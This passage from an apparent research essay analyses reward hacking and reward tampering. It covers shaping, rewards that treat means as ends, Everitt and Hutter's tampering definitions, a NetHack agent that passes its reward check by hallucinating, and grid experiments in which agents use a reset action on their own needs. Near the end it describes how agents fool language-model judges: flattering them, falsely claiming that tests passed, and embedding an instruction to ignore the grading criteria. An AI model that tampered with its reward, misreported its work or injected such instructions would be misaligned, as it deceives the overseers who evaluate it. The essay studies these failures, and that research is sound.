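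Several learning algorithms estimate the return to expect from each action in each state and correct those estimates with experience. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, under these algorithms, an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose initial estimates already include the potential. Shaping of this kind therefore gives the agent a head start, which may let it reach an exploit that it would never reach without shaping, even though the optimal policy stays the same.

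Better optimization of a single reward can have the same effect as adding a second one. Skalse and colleagues describe work on Half-Cheetah, a standard simulated running task, in which an improved method produced a cartwheeling motion that outperformed earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. They also point to experiments in which the proxy and the intended reward rise together until the intended reward suddenly collapses and the proxy keeps climbing. An agent may therefore behave well on a reward only because it can't yet optimize that reward well enough to exploit it.

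This weakens the case for treating supplied skill as a danger specific to combining rewards. Larger networks, longer training or a curriculum of easier tasks could supply the same skill. Combining rewards does add a practical risk, because developers may test the components separately, find both harmless, and have no reason to suspect the flawed one.

Shaping doesn't rule out learner failure either. The theorem describes the optimal policy but doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), which takes its shaping from a language model, acknowledges that a bad potential can slow learning without limit and, in the extreme, steer exploration away from the useful parts of the environment. The pilot experiment ran without the language model's shaping, so whether it helps or hinders in practice is unknown.

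Learner failure is also the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires knowing the optimal policy. Researchers can compute that policy in a small grid world but not in NetHack, so they cannot directly check a claim that the optimal policy for the summed reward would have walked to the oracle.

### Rewards that treat means as ends

One natural choice of potential is the optimal value function, V*, which gives the return an agent can expect from each state if it acts optimally from then on. Klassen notes that using V* would make learning easy. The best action then earns a shaped reward of zero on average, and any worse action earns less, so the agent no longer needs to look ahead.

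Paying V* itself as a reward is a different matter. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study rewards that mix the two together. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else. A reward function r should express the terminal goals. A state that is merely a step on the way has a high value V* but no reward of its own. They say that a proxy r̂ conflates reward and value if, after rescaling and shifting, it equals

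(1 − β)r + βV*

for some β above 0 and up to 1. The larger β is, the more the proxy pays for means.

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. When it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. There it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which pays a large reward M and then sends it back to the common state. Marklund and colleagues judge policies by their average reward per step. The best policy always moves on, and it earns

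ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε).

Take ε = 0.01 and M = 100. The best policy then averages about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 2 for being in the instrumental goal, which seems modest next to a final reward of 100. The reward there rises from −1 to 1. An agent that stays there collects 1 at every step, while one that keeps moving averages 0.99. So the optimal policy for the proxy is to go to the instrumental goal and never leave. Under the intended reward, this policy earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

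The bonus is so dangerous because the agent can rarely collect the final reward. Each visit to the terminal goal requires about 100 steps of waiting in the common state. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this environment, any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, produces the worst result once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment vulnerable. Some states have high reward but the agent can't visit them often, and the agent can often visit other states that have high value but poor reward. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of conflation to be too restrictive for real settings. But they point to an agent in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge whose learned reward fits the pattern. The agent has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. It can complete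 the level only once, because that ends the game, but it can stand on the top rung for any length of time, and the trained agent stays there indefinitely.

#### Where the confusion comes from

Designers sometimes add rewards for means by hand, as in the bicycle case. Marklund and colleagues focus more on reward models, which can learn such rewards from ordinary preferences. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, a learner that ignores her reasons will infer that she likes the taste.

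The same thing happens when people compare short stretches of an agent's behaviour. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a stretch by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. The standard method for training a reward model assumes that they judge only by the rewards. If people compare single steps from the same starting state, with unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the reward model learns V* exactly, apart from a constant. In the three-state example with the numbers above, V* is about 97 points higher at the instrumental goal than at the common state, and about 99 points higher at the terminal goal. The reward model would therefore give nearly as much reward for being at the instrumental goal as for reaching the terminal goal, and the optimal policy is again to stay at the instrumental goal.

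Conflation is a weighted sum of r and V*, so it has the form of a composite reward. But it does not fit the definition of misalignment by composition, because V* is unacceptable on its own. In this example, an agent trained only on V* behaves as badly as possible.

#### How far this explains the NetHack agent

Preferences like Llama's should produce this confusion. Players don't want to open a door for its own sake, but the message "The door opens." tends to precede discoveries. Klissarov and colleagues say that their reward favors events likely to lead to progress, which brings it "conceptually closer to a value function". They regard this as a strength because the agent doesn't have to work out which early events led to later success.

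The oracle task also has the two properties that Marklund and colleagues warn about. Success ends the task, so the agent can collect its reward only once, whereas messages can appear repeatedly. Dividing by the message count protects the agent. Without that division, the agent in the game-score task got stuck in loops that closely resemble the behavior of the agent on the ladder.

The hallucinating agent goes through a series of steps and, according to the oracle check, finishes the task, rather than lingering over a means that is rewarded as if it were an end. If rewards for means contributed, they probably did so earlier, by helping the agent reach a flaw in the other component. That would be a case of supplied skill rather than conflict, though the published results don't settle the question.

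## Theory: what counts as tampering, and where a badly combined reward begins

The theory of added rewards treats the reward function as fixed. The designers pick the components and weights, and the agent can only choose a policy. A theory of tampering must also allow the agent's actions to change the reward function or its inputs. Everitt and Hutter, with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, describe how this can happen.

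### Three routes from action to reward

Everitt and Hutter draw a decision problem as a diagram whose arrows stand for causal influence. An action A can affect the reward R in three ways:

- A → S → R, through the state of the world S. The agent pushes a diamond into the goal area, and the reward rises because the diamond is there. Designers want this route.
- A → Θ → R, through the reward function. Θ stands for the function's adjustable parts, such as its weights.
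- A → Θᴼ → O → R, through the input. The reward function reads an observation O instead of the state itself, and Θᴼ stands for the way observations depend on the state.

The observed reward at time t is R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ is the reward parameters in force at that time. The intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ*), where Θ* expresses what the designers want.

A route to tampering matters only if using it raises the observed reward, so a diagram can rule out a reason to tamper but can't prove that one exists. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) work through several such diagrams. An agent can gain by falsifying its observations only if its reward depends on them. Basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world may remove the reason to cover a camera, but it adds two targets for tampering, the stored belief and the routine that updates it.

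An agent can influence its reward function without tampering with it, because designers often want the function to change, for instance when a user corrects it. Everitt and Hutter therefore introduce intended conditions, under which the designers expect the implemented function to end up matching the intended one. The designers may have stated or merely assumed these conditions. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by making one of the conditions fail.

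Their rocks-and-diamonds grid shows why the conditions are needed. The reward at each step is

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want diamonds only, but the weights start out the wrong way round, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user puts the weights right. Two other tiles are the switches that flip the weights. The intended conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't visit the switches. With one diamond and two rocks in the grid, the agent's options compare like this once everything is in place:

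| What the agent does | Diamond weight | Rock weight | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user and pushes in both rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Visits the user and pushes in the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user, flips the diamond switch and pushes in everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

An agent that gathers rocks and avoids the user is tampering, even though it leaves the reward function as the designers wrote it, because it avoids the correction they relied on. An agent that visits the user causes both weights to change, but this is not tampering because the change is that correction.

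Input tampering has a similar definition. An agent tampers with the input if it changes the relationship between the facts that matter for the task and what the reward function reads, beyond the range the designers intended. A robot's camera image changes whenever the robot turns its head, but designers expect that, so it isn't tampering. The definition specifies facts that matter for the task because it would otherwise miss some cases. If a robot tapes a picture of a diamond over its lens, the camera still records whatever is in front of it, so its relationship to the world as a whole is intact, but the image no longer shows where the diamonds are.

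Both definitions depend on the designers' point of view. The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In such a model of the grid, the switch positions are part of the state. The reward is a fixed function of the whole state, and an agent that flips a switch has merely reached a state with a reward of 3. Everitt and Hutter conclude that a standard decision process is not enough to determine whether reward-function tampering took place. Someone has to specify which part of the world is the reward function and what the agent must not do to it.

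### Armstrong's narrow measurement channel

Whether an AI is wireheading at all can depend on what its designers want. Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, imagines an AI whose reward depends on whether a human tester presses a button. The AI tricks the tester into pressing it, which looks like wireheading. But suppose the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave. Tricking the inspector is now what the developers want, so the same software behaving in the same way is not wireheading.

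Armstrong's *Defining AI wireheading* turns this into a definition that doesn't require labelling a diagram beforehand. Given some implicit goal, an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards the goal, it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure the goal, and the channel fails to measure it afterwards.

Armstrong's main example is a weather-controlling AI that gets a reward for raising air pressure. It could rewrite its reward counter, threaten the people who decide on its reward, or set all the world's barometers to read high. It could also build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air. Armstrong counts all of these as wireheading. If the AI instead fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, it still hasn't done what anyone wanted, but the pressure really is higher. Armstrong doesn't count this as wireheading because the AI has acted on the whole atmosphere, not on a much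 smaller thing that measures it.

The word "narrow" makes the boundary of wireheading vague, as Armstrong acknowledges. If the domes grow until they merge into a single dome around the planet, the AI is wireheading at the start and not at the end, but no particular size marks the change. One commenter replied that the intermediate cases may never come up, since no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. That may be true of domes, but it doesn't settle another of Armstrong's examples, the racing boat that circles to hit the same targets. Armstrong thinks this probably isn't wireheading, because hitting targets is much of what the game's small world has to offer. The same circling in a rich city-building game might be wireheading. So the verdict can change with the richness of the surrounding world, even if the agent gets its reward in the same way.

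### The delusion box

An earlier thought experiment isolates input tampering. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau place a "delusion box" between an agent and the world. The box runs any program the agent gives it, and the program can replace the agent's observations. They ask which of four idealised agents, all with unlimited computing power, would use the box.

The reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 forever. Suppose it thinks the box exists with probability p, and expects an average reward of r̄ if it doesn't use the box. Using the box is worth more than p. Not using it is worth less than pr̄ + (1 − p), even if we generously assume that a world without a box would pay the maximum. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

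p > 1 / (2 − r̄).

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, the agent has to be about 67% sure that the box exists. At an average of 0.9, it has to be about 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations pass a test, and each step of delay halves that utility. If reaching the goal takes 10 steps and the box can fake the right observations in 3, the agent does better using the box whenever its chance of working is above 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation, so it programs the box to output something easy to predict.

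Only the knowledge-seeking agent is different. It looks for observations that rule out as many of its hypotheses about the world as possible. It learns little from a program it wrote itself, so Ring and Orseau argue that it won't consistently use the box. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) cautions that Ring and Orseau's arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau are careful to call them "arguments".

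The hallucinating NetHack agent most resembles the goal-seeking agent, because the oracle check tests what the screen displays and passing it ends the task. Hallucination is a limited delusion box, however, because the agent can't choose what it sees and has to wait for the right monster to appear.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, show what would make such a box unattractive to an agent. In their chess example, a judge gives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the agent may alter the sensor that reports it. If honest play wins 60% of the time and loses the rest, a reward maximiser expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from playing and 1 from altering the sensor, so it alters the sensor. An agent that instead scores the position on the board gains nothing by altering the sensor. But somebody has to write down a score for states of the world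 in terms of the agent's internal representation of them, which may be manageable for chess but is much harder for a goal like making people happy.

### Does wireheading require an agent that aims at reward?

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner uses the box because it predicts that reward will follow. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that trained agents do not, in general, optimise reward. Instead, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If a robot gets a reward for putting away trash, training strengthens its habits of recognising trash, seeking it out and putting it away. The robot may never acquire the goal of getting reward, in which case it has no reason to look for its reward counter.

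Turner's claim is about policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely if high reward followed them. Klissarov and colleagues trained their NetHack agent with one such method (PPO), so the argument applies to it. The agent could have learned the hallucination trick without representing reward at all. If it hallucinated an oracle by accident a few times during training, the updates would have made the preceding steps more likely.

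Critics reply that this covers too few kinds of learner. An agent that plans using a model of the world and a prediction of reward may well choose to tamper without having done so before. Planning might also prevent tampering, as a commenter on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* suggests. A cleaning robot that judged plans by its current idea of a clean room would reject breaking its camera, because it would predict more trash lying around as a result. But another commenter points out that the robot's current values might favour tampering. For instance, a robot with values derived from a language model might rate highly any plan that ends in feeling amazingly good.

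Turner has since become less confident that trained systems won't seek reward for its own sake. One reason is that language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it.

One can call an exploit wireheading without settling the dispute. Everitt and Hutter define tampering by what the agent's actions did to the reward process, and they deliberately assume little about what kind of agent can do it. The agent's aim matters more for predicting what it will do next. An agent that has merely learned one trick will probably repeat it where it still works, whereas an agent that aims at reward has a reason to look for another trick once the first is blocked.

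Majha and colleagues also give a behavioural definition, in which an agent is vulnerable to wireheading if it acts differently from an otherwise similar agent that has no access to its own internal parts. This definition doesn't refer to motives, but applying it still requires deciding what counts as an internal part.

### Who set the weight?

The rocks-and-diamonds reward is a weighted sum, so it can illustrate the difference between tampering and a badly combined reward. If the grid had no user or switches and the designers mistakenly set both weights to +1, the agent would push in the diamond and both rocks, for an observed reward of 3 and an intended reward of −1. An agent that flipped the switch itself would end up with the same weights, objects and rewards. The first case is a badly combined reward because the designers set the wrong weight, and the second is tampering because the agent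 did.

Tampering and a badly combined reward need different repairs. One of Everitt and Hutter's remedies for tampering is an agent that scores all future states with its current weights, so it gains nothing from more generous weights later. Some versions of this agent take into account that their future selves will follow whatever weights are then in force. In the original grid, such an agent protects its current weights by avoiding the user, and gathers rocks. A version that ignores which weights its future selves will follow has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches, and gathers diamonds as intended. But if the designers chose the wrong weights and there is no user to correct them, both versions will maximise the wrong reward.

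Misalignment by composition requires every reward component to lead to acceptable behaviour on its own, so not every badly combined reward qualifies. A component that rewards bringing in rocks is bad by itself, because an agent trained only on that component would bring in rocks. The hypothetical cleaning robot that throws out its owner's shoes does meet the requirement.

Suppose the robot can set those weights itself, using a dial that moves weight between its two components, a clear floor and quiet. The two weights always add up to 1. Throwing out the shoes scores 8 at any setting. Vacuuming scores 10 with all the weight on the floor, and parking scores 10 with all the weight on quiet. A robot that maximised its observed reward would turn the dial all the way to one side and then vacuum or park. It would clearly have tampered, but it would not throw out the shoes.

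This holds for any pair of components with such a dial. A policy's return changes linearly as the dial turns, so the highest return always lies at one end, where only one component counts. If each component alone leads to acceptable behaviour, this kind of tampering will too. That is no longer guaranteed if the robot can raise each weight separately. It would then raise both to their limits, and if those limits are equal, the shoes would go in the rubbish again.

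### Did the NetHack agent tamper?

The NetHack agent changed no weights, and the code ran outside the game, where the agent's actions couldn't reach the reward function. The only kind of tampering left to consider is input tampering. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* notes that input tampering requires only that the reward function lack access to the full state, so it can happen inside a game.

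There is a good case that tampering did happen here. Klissarov and colleagues define the reward as a function of the observation, which normally shows where the oracle is. Once the agent hallucinates, the oracle's symbol no longer means that the oracle is there, much as a picture taped over a lens doesn't show what is in front of it. Dharna and colleagues describe the reward function as "blind to the hallucination". Armstrong's definition also fits, because the symbol in a neighbouring cell is a narrow measurement of a journey through at least five dungeon levels.

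The Enter trick from the discussion of D'Oro's post is the most telling detail, because the last step to the reward changes only the display. While the agent presses Enter, neither it nor the monster moves, and nothing in the dungeon has changed when the check gives the reward.

The case against counting hallucination as tampering is that it is an ordinary part of the game. In the formal model that Klissarov and colleagues use, the rule linking states to observations is fixed. The agent never alters this rule, but moves to a state in which it produces useful observations. On this view, the designers wrote a bad check. Africa and Ting say that in ordinary reward hacking, the function correctly measures what its designers built it to measure, but this is a poor stand-in for what they want. Hallucination fits that description if the designers built the check to detect a symbol, because the check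 did detect it.

The successful repair also suggests gaming, since the oracle-sober task only added a condition to the check and nobody had to shield the display from the agent. But it doesn't prove the exploit was gaming, because a better rule can sometimes defeat input tampering as well. Everitt and Hutter show that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, a reward function that reads the whole history of actions and observations can avoid the problem. In their grid with fake diamonds, such a function could reward only an agent that steps up, steps right and then stops, though this is hardly practical.

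There is a stronger case for calling the NetHack agent's behavior tampering than for calling it gaming. The agent got its reward because the screen showed an oracle that wasn't there, whereas the robot arm that flipped its Lego block actually raised the face whose height determined its reward. The NetHack case would be gaming only if the designers cared about the symbol itself, and the name of the task suggests they didn't.

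### Noise, rescaling, feedback and judges

Other cases are harder because designers want the agent to have some influence on the reward process.

A curious agent receives a high intrinsic reward when it fails to predict what it sees. In a familiar thought experiment, such an agent finds a television showing random static and never leaves. The static is unpredictable and the agent is really seeing it, so the agent is gaming a poor measure of discovery. If it injected noise into its own camera instead, it would cut the link between the image and the room, which is tampering. The delusion box can be an example of either. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the argument that a knowledge-seeking agent will prefer the real world depends on the box being unable to produce all observations at random with equal probability. A box with a source of true randomness would be like the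 noisy television, except that the agent could carry it around.

The television can also expose a badly chosen weight. *Goal Hijacking*, an undated web page, notes that the total intrinsic reward is at most βR/(1 − γ), where β is its weight and R is the largest bonus per step. With β = 0.1, R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 10. A goal worth 50 that lies 200 steps away is worth only about 6.7 after discounting, so an agent that gets the full bonus from the static does better to keep watching. Raising the goal's reward to 100 makes it worth about 13.4, and the agent then does better to pursue the goal. The designers set all of these numbers, so the fault is a design error, not tampering by the agent. Whether it is also misalignment by composition depends on how one judges an agent trained on curiosity alone, which would watch the television too. That behavior could be considered a failure to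 explore or harmless.

Rescaling reward components gives the agent more influence over how they are weighted. Designers may divide each component by the recent spread of its values, so that no component dominates because its numbers are large. Suppose a component has a weight of 1 and its standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5 because the agent has settled somewhere uneventful. Its effective weight rises from 0.5 to 2, although the nominal weight is unchanged. The designers chose a formula that depends on the agent's behaviour, so ordinary drift of this sort is part of the combined reward rather than tampering. It may well be a flaw, because a combination that was safe at one set of effective weights can become unsafe at another. It would be tampering if the designers were relying on the rescaling data to come from ordinary attempts at the task, and the agent learned to hold a component flat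 so that a later burst would count for more.

The message count in Klissarov and colleagues' reward is a simple, related case, since the agent changes it just by playing. The designers intended that, but an agent that wiped the counts mid-episode would be tampering. An agent may also be able to game the reward without tampering. In a version that favoured gold, the highest-rated messages included both "$ - 2 gold pieces." and "$ - 4 gold pieces.", which presumably have separate counts, so an agent could collect fresh rewards by varying the amounts it picked up.

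If a component learns from feedback, the agent may tamper with that feedback. One of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical agents receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update, which replaces the reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. They also mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to generate more "likes". If that is true, and the intended task is to serve useful content, they would count it as tampering by systems already in use.

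But an agent that performs well also changes the feedback it gets, and that is the whole point of feedback. The 2016 paper by Everitt and Hutter contains a condition that helps to separate the two. An action should not, on average, shift the agent's belief about what its user wants:

belief before acting = average belief after seeing the evidence.

Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that its user wants rocks or diamonds. If it asks an honest user, it can't predict the answer, so the probability it expects to assign to each option afterwards is still 50% on average. If it frightens the user into saying "rocks", it knows beforehand what it will come to believe. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge for milk while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

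The condition doesn't catch every bad influence. An agent that forcibly interrogates its user for an honest answer would pass, as Everitt and Hutter recognise in their later discussion of learning processes that the agent can't influence. The NetHack agent couldn't influence Llama's preferences, because Llama had already given them all. In Zheng and colleagues' later method, the agent at least affects which messages the language model judges.

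A language model that grades an agent's text is harder still, because the text is both the work and the judge's main evidence about it. Take three answers that each win an undeserved high mark:

- One flatters the reader, and the judge has a weakness for flattery. The judge has read the answer correctly and given it the score it gives to such answers. This is gaming.
- Another falsely states that the program it describes passed all its tests, and the judge has no way to check. The agent has fed the reward function false information about the world, which is input tampering.
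- The last contains an instruction to ignore the grading criteria and award full marks, and the judge obeys.

Whether the last answer counts as tampering depends on what the designers consider the reward function to be. If it is the judge's network together with its grading prompt, the answer is ordinary input and the agent gamed a function that never changed. If it is the set of criteria the judge was applying, the agent replaced the function, which is reward-function tampering. The second reading is closer to what designers usually have in mind, since they rely on the criteria to determine the mark, but it blurs the boundary between tampering and persuasion. A long, confident answer may also cause a judge to apply its criteria less strictly, without mentioning them.

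### The rule and the choices behind it

These cases suggest a rule. An exploit is tampering if the agent changed part of the reward process and so broke a condition the designers relied on. The reward process includes the reward components, their weights and scaling, the feedback that trains them, and the link between the facts that matter and the reward function's input. If the agent broke no such condition and the total reward still favours bad behaviour, the designers built a bad reward. The composition is at fault if each component alone would have led to acceptable behaviour.

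Majha and colleagues conjecture that all misalignment is either wireheading or specification gaming. Misalignment by composition is not a third category, because it describes how a training reward came to produce one or the other.

A recording of the agent is not enough to apply the rule. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* makes a similar point about reward hacking in general, which it treats as a relation between a model, the reward it trained on and the true reward. To identify tampering, one also needs to know which parts of the system make up the reward process, which influences on it the designers allow, and which facts it should track. Designers could reasonably make these choices differently. One team might regard a running average as part of the reward function, and another as part of the environment.

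The choices cause much less trouble if designers write them down before training, because whether the agent visited a forbidden switch is then a question of fact. If they wait until they have seen the exploit, they can describe almost any tampering as the result of a poorly written rule by treating whatever the agent interfered with as part of the ordinary state.

The original NetHack task does not appear to state that finding the oracle counts only if the agent isn't hallucinating. Calling the agent's behavior tampering therefore relies on an unstated condition, which Everitt and Hutter's definition permits.

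## Experiments that let an agent tamper with its reward

People can still argue about whether the hallucinating NetHack agent tampered with its reward. Researchers can settle such a question in advance by designing an environment that includes a way to tamper and stating that using it is not part of the task. They train otherwise identical agents with and without that option.

Metoyer let agents tamper with their reward in small grid worlds, and also trained agents on the task reward alone. The results are therefore relevant to both tampering and the combination of rewards.

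### A reward for relieving needs

In the main task, DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It sees only a 7-by-7 patch of cells. Reaching the goal at step t earns 1 − 0.9t/640, so a quick solution earns nearly 1. Failing to reach it earns nothing. Early in training, the agent rarely reaches the goal, so Metoyer adds an intrinsic reward called satiation.

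The agent has three simulated needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number h between 0 and 1. It starts every episode at 0.5 and grows by a small amount g at each step. Picking something up or changing the state of a door empties the matching need, and each new view lowers the need for new views by 0.1. The agent's overall drive is

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²,

and the satiation reward at each step is the fall in drive:

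r = D(before) − D(after).

The drive at the start is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Picking up the key straight away removes one of the three needs and gives a reward of about 0.25. The reward is slightly negative when the needs grow and nothing relieves them.

MiniGrid, the software behind these tasks, gives the agent seven actions. One of them, "done", normally has no effect. In the tampering runs it sets all three needs to zero, so an agent that chooses it on the first step collects the full 0.75 without touching the key or the door.

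### The same seeds with and without the reset

Metoyer trained every agent for 2 million steps with PPO, which was also used to train the NetHack agent. Where satiation was included, it had the same weight as the task reward. The table covers DoorKey with needs that grow by 1/160 per step. Each row covers 20 training runs, and all rows use the same 20 random seeds. A run counts as solved if the agent's success rate averages at least 90% over the last tenth of training.

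| Training reward | Runs solved | Mean success over all of training | Share of steps spent on the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 11 of 20 | 0.438 | – |
| Task reward plus satiation | 20 of 20 | 0.901 | – |
| The same, with a free reset | 1 of 20 | 0.042 | 6.1% |
| The same, with a cost of 0.01 per reset | 3 of 20 | 0.147 | 4.3% |
| The same, with a cost of 0.1 per reset | 20 of 20 | 0.601 | 1.0% |
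| The same, with a cost of 1 per reset | 20 of 20 | 0.816 | 0.0% |

Satiation helped a lot until the agent could reset its needs, and then it was worse than no added reward. The difference between 11 solved runs and 1 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006).

These runs used advantage normalization. PPO judges an action by its advantage, which is how much better it turned out than expected, and normalization rescales the advantages in each small batch of experience to a common spread. Without normalization, agents trained on the task reward alone solved no runs, so no change could lower the count. Agents with satiation still solved 20 of 20, and adding the reset reduced this to 0. Across the runs with and without normalization, at two rates of growth, agents with satiation solved 71 of 80 runs without the reset and 2 of 80 with it.

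In KeyCorridor, another grid task, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Agents solved it in 20 of 20 runs with or without satiation, but in none once they could reset their needs. This is in some ways the more striking result, because the task reward alone had been enough.

### Solving the task would have paid more

One would naturally suppose that the agents gave up the task because resetting paid better. It didn't.

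The satiation rewards over an episode add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

The drive can't go below zero, so this total can't exceed the starting drive of 0.75. Pressing the reset repeatedly doesn't raise the limit, because an agent that waits 80 steps between presses loses 0.75 as its needs grow, and each press only gains that 0.75 back. Discounting doesn't help either, because the loss comes before the gain, so it counts for more.

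An agent that never solves the task earns no task reward, so its total reward is at most 0.75. Metoyer computed shortest solutions for 200 sampled DoorKey layouts and found a median length of 17 steps. A 17-step solution earns about 0.83 in discounted task reward, plus the satiation the agent collects on the way. At a growth rate of 1/160, the shortest solution earned at least 1.419 in total on every layout. Adding one or two resets raised that minimum to 1.481.

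The best policy for the combined reward presses the reset once or twice and then solves the task. Value iteration, which computes optimal policies exactly, gave the same answer on a smaller and simpler grid. Tampering was worth only 0.012 more there than solving the task without tampering, because fetching the key and opening the door already relieves most of the agent's needs.

Metoyer did the layout calculations after the experiments, and they assume full knowledge of the layout, whereas the trained agent sees only part of it. The runs without the reset suggest that an agent with this limited view could still have done better. Agents in those runs had the same view, took about 20 steps when they solved the task, and had almost stopped pressing "done" by the end of training, so their policies would work just as well if "done" reset the needs. A 20-step solution earns about 0.80 in discounted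 task reward, which exceeds the limit for an agent that fails.

The failure therefore came from the learner, not from a conflict between the two rewards. Access to its reward can evidently make an agent fail even when the optimal policy would barely use that access. Many theoretical accounts of wireheading, including Ring and Orseau's delusion box, instead describe an agent that tampers because tampering is optimal.

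### What the agents learned instead

The results only partly support the claim that PPO learned to wirehead. An agent choosing uniformly at random among the seven actions would press the reset on 14.3% of steps. The agents in the main comparison pressed it on 6.1%, and on 27% when the needs grew faster, at 1/40 per step. The agents' choices were close to random overall, and their episodes lasted almost until the time limit. Across the DoorKey settings, the agents picked up a key in 73–92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14–17%.

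The agents' needs nevertheless stayed low. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents on the 200 layouts, they collected 93–96% of the maximum satiation reward and almost no task reward.

Metoyer offers an explanation but didn't test it. With a free reset available, an almost random policy already gets nearly all the satiation it can. Each press brings an immediate reward, while the goal reward is rare, so PPO mostly learns when to press. Normalization may make this worse by letting the frequent relief set the scale for each batch.

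The training logs fit this account. In 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs with the reset, the agent reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps. In 77 of those runs the agent still failed, and only 7 of the 77 showed partial learning followed by a decline. Most of these agents therefore never acquired the skill, rather than acquiring it and then abandoning it for the reset.

That leaves the learner's settings as an obvious possible cause. PPO's entropy bonus rewards an agent for varying its choices, and Metoyer tested only one size of bonus. With a smaller bonus or a different algorithm, the agent might not have stayed stuck.

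### A price on the reset

A surprisingly small penalty for each press was enough to make the agent return to the task. On the small grid, which leaves out the need for new views, the optimal policy stops tampering when the penalty exceeds about 0.011, even though a press on the first step brings 0.5 in relief. The agent can get most of that relief from the key and the door anyway, so pressing mainly brings it sooner.

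With a penalty of 0.01, just below this threshold, the agents still pressed the reset about 27 times per episode and mostly failed the task. With a penalty of 0.1, all 20 runs succeeded. This surprised Metoyer, who had predicted that about 17 agents would keep tampering and only 3 would solve the task. The agents still learned more slowly than those without a reset, even though the higher penalty meant the reset was no longer worth using.

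The charge adds a negative component to the reward. It lowers the total reward for using the reset but leaves the reset in place. A designer who knows about the exploit can add this charge, but could usually just remove the button instead. The result also doesn't show that a badly combined reward caused the failure, since a penalty can discourage tampering whatever its cause.

### Farming is a separate failure

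Farming, in which the agent keeps dropping the key and picking it up again, doesn't require a reset. Metoyer measures farming in runs where "done" does nothing. An agent counts as a farmer if it averages more than five rewarded repeats per episode and doesn't solve the task.

In DoorKey with normalization on, none of 20 agents farmed at a growth rate of 1/160, 9 did at 1/40 and 18 did at 1/30. With normalization off, none farmed. In KeyCorridor, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training but later stopped, and every run solved the task. The reset, by contrast, ruined learning in both tasks, with normalization on or off. Without the reset, no agent farmed at the growth rate used in the main comparison, so farming can't have been the original problem there.

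Farming satiation is also a poor strategy. Dropping and regrabbing the key keeps one need low while the other two rise towards their maximum. Nine farming agents from a run with very fast growth averaged a discounted return of −0.936, while the best solutions on the same layouts all earned at least 0.966. Metoyer suspected that agents fall into farming before they discover the goal, and tested this by starting some agents in the goal's room early in training. Ten of 20 still became farmers, compared with 9 without the head start.

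For comparison, another set of agents received a fixed bonus for every rewarded event, with no limit on the total. All 20 collected it repeatedly, with about 297 pick-ups and 77 points of bonus per episode, while solving the task was worth at most 1 point. The problem there was the reward itself, because even perfect performance on the task would have earned far less than collecting the bonus.

### Did combining the rewards matter?

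Metoyer reports no run on satiation without the task reward. Only such a run could confirm that this is misalignment by composition.

Under the formula, when the reset is available, the optimal policy for an agent rewarded only for satiation is to press the button at every step, which keeps its needs at zero and earns the full 0.75. This policy never touches the door. If training found it, satiation would normally be considered a bad component, and the combined reward would not qualify as misalignment by composition. It would be strange to call this agent useless but harmless, like the parked cleaning robot, because pressing the button is exactly the tampering that the experiment is about.

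Combining the rewards mattered in a looser sense. In KeyCorridor, agents solved the task in every run with the task reward alone and in every run with the combined reward but no reset, so removing either the satiation reward or the reset would have prevented the failure. The comparison with and without the reset keeps the combined reward fixed, so it shows that access to the needs made the difference for this reward, but it can't rule out that adding satiation to the task reward contributed.

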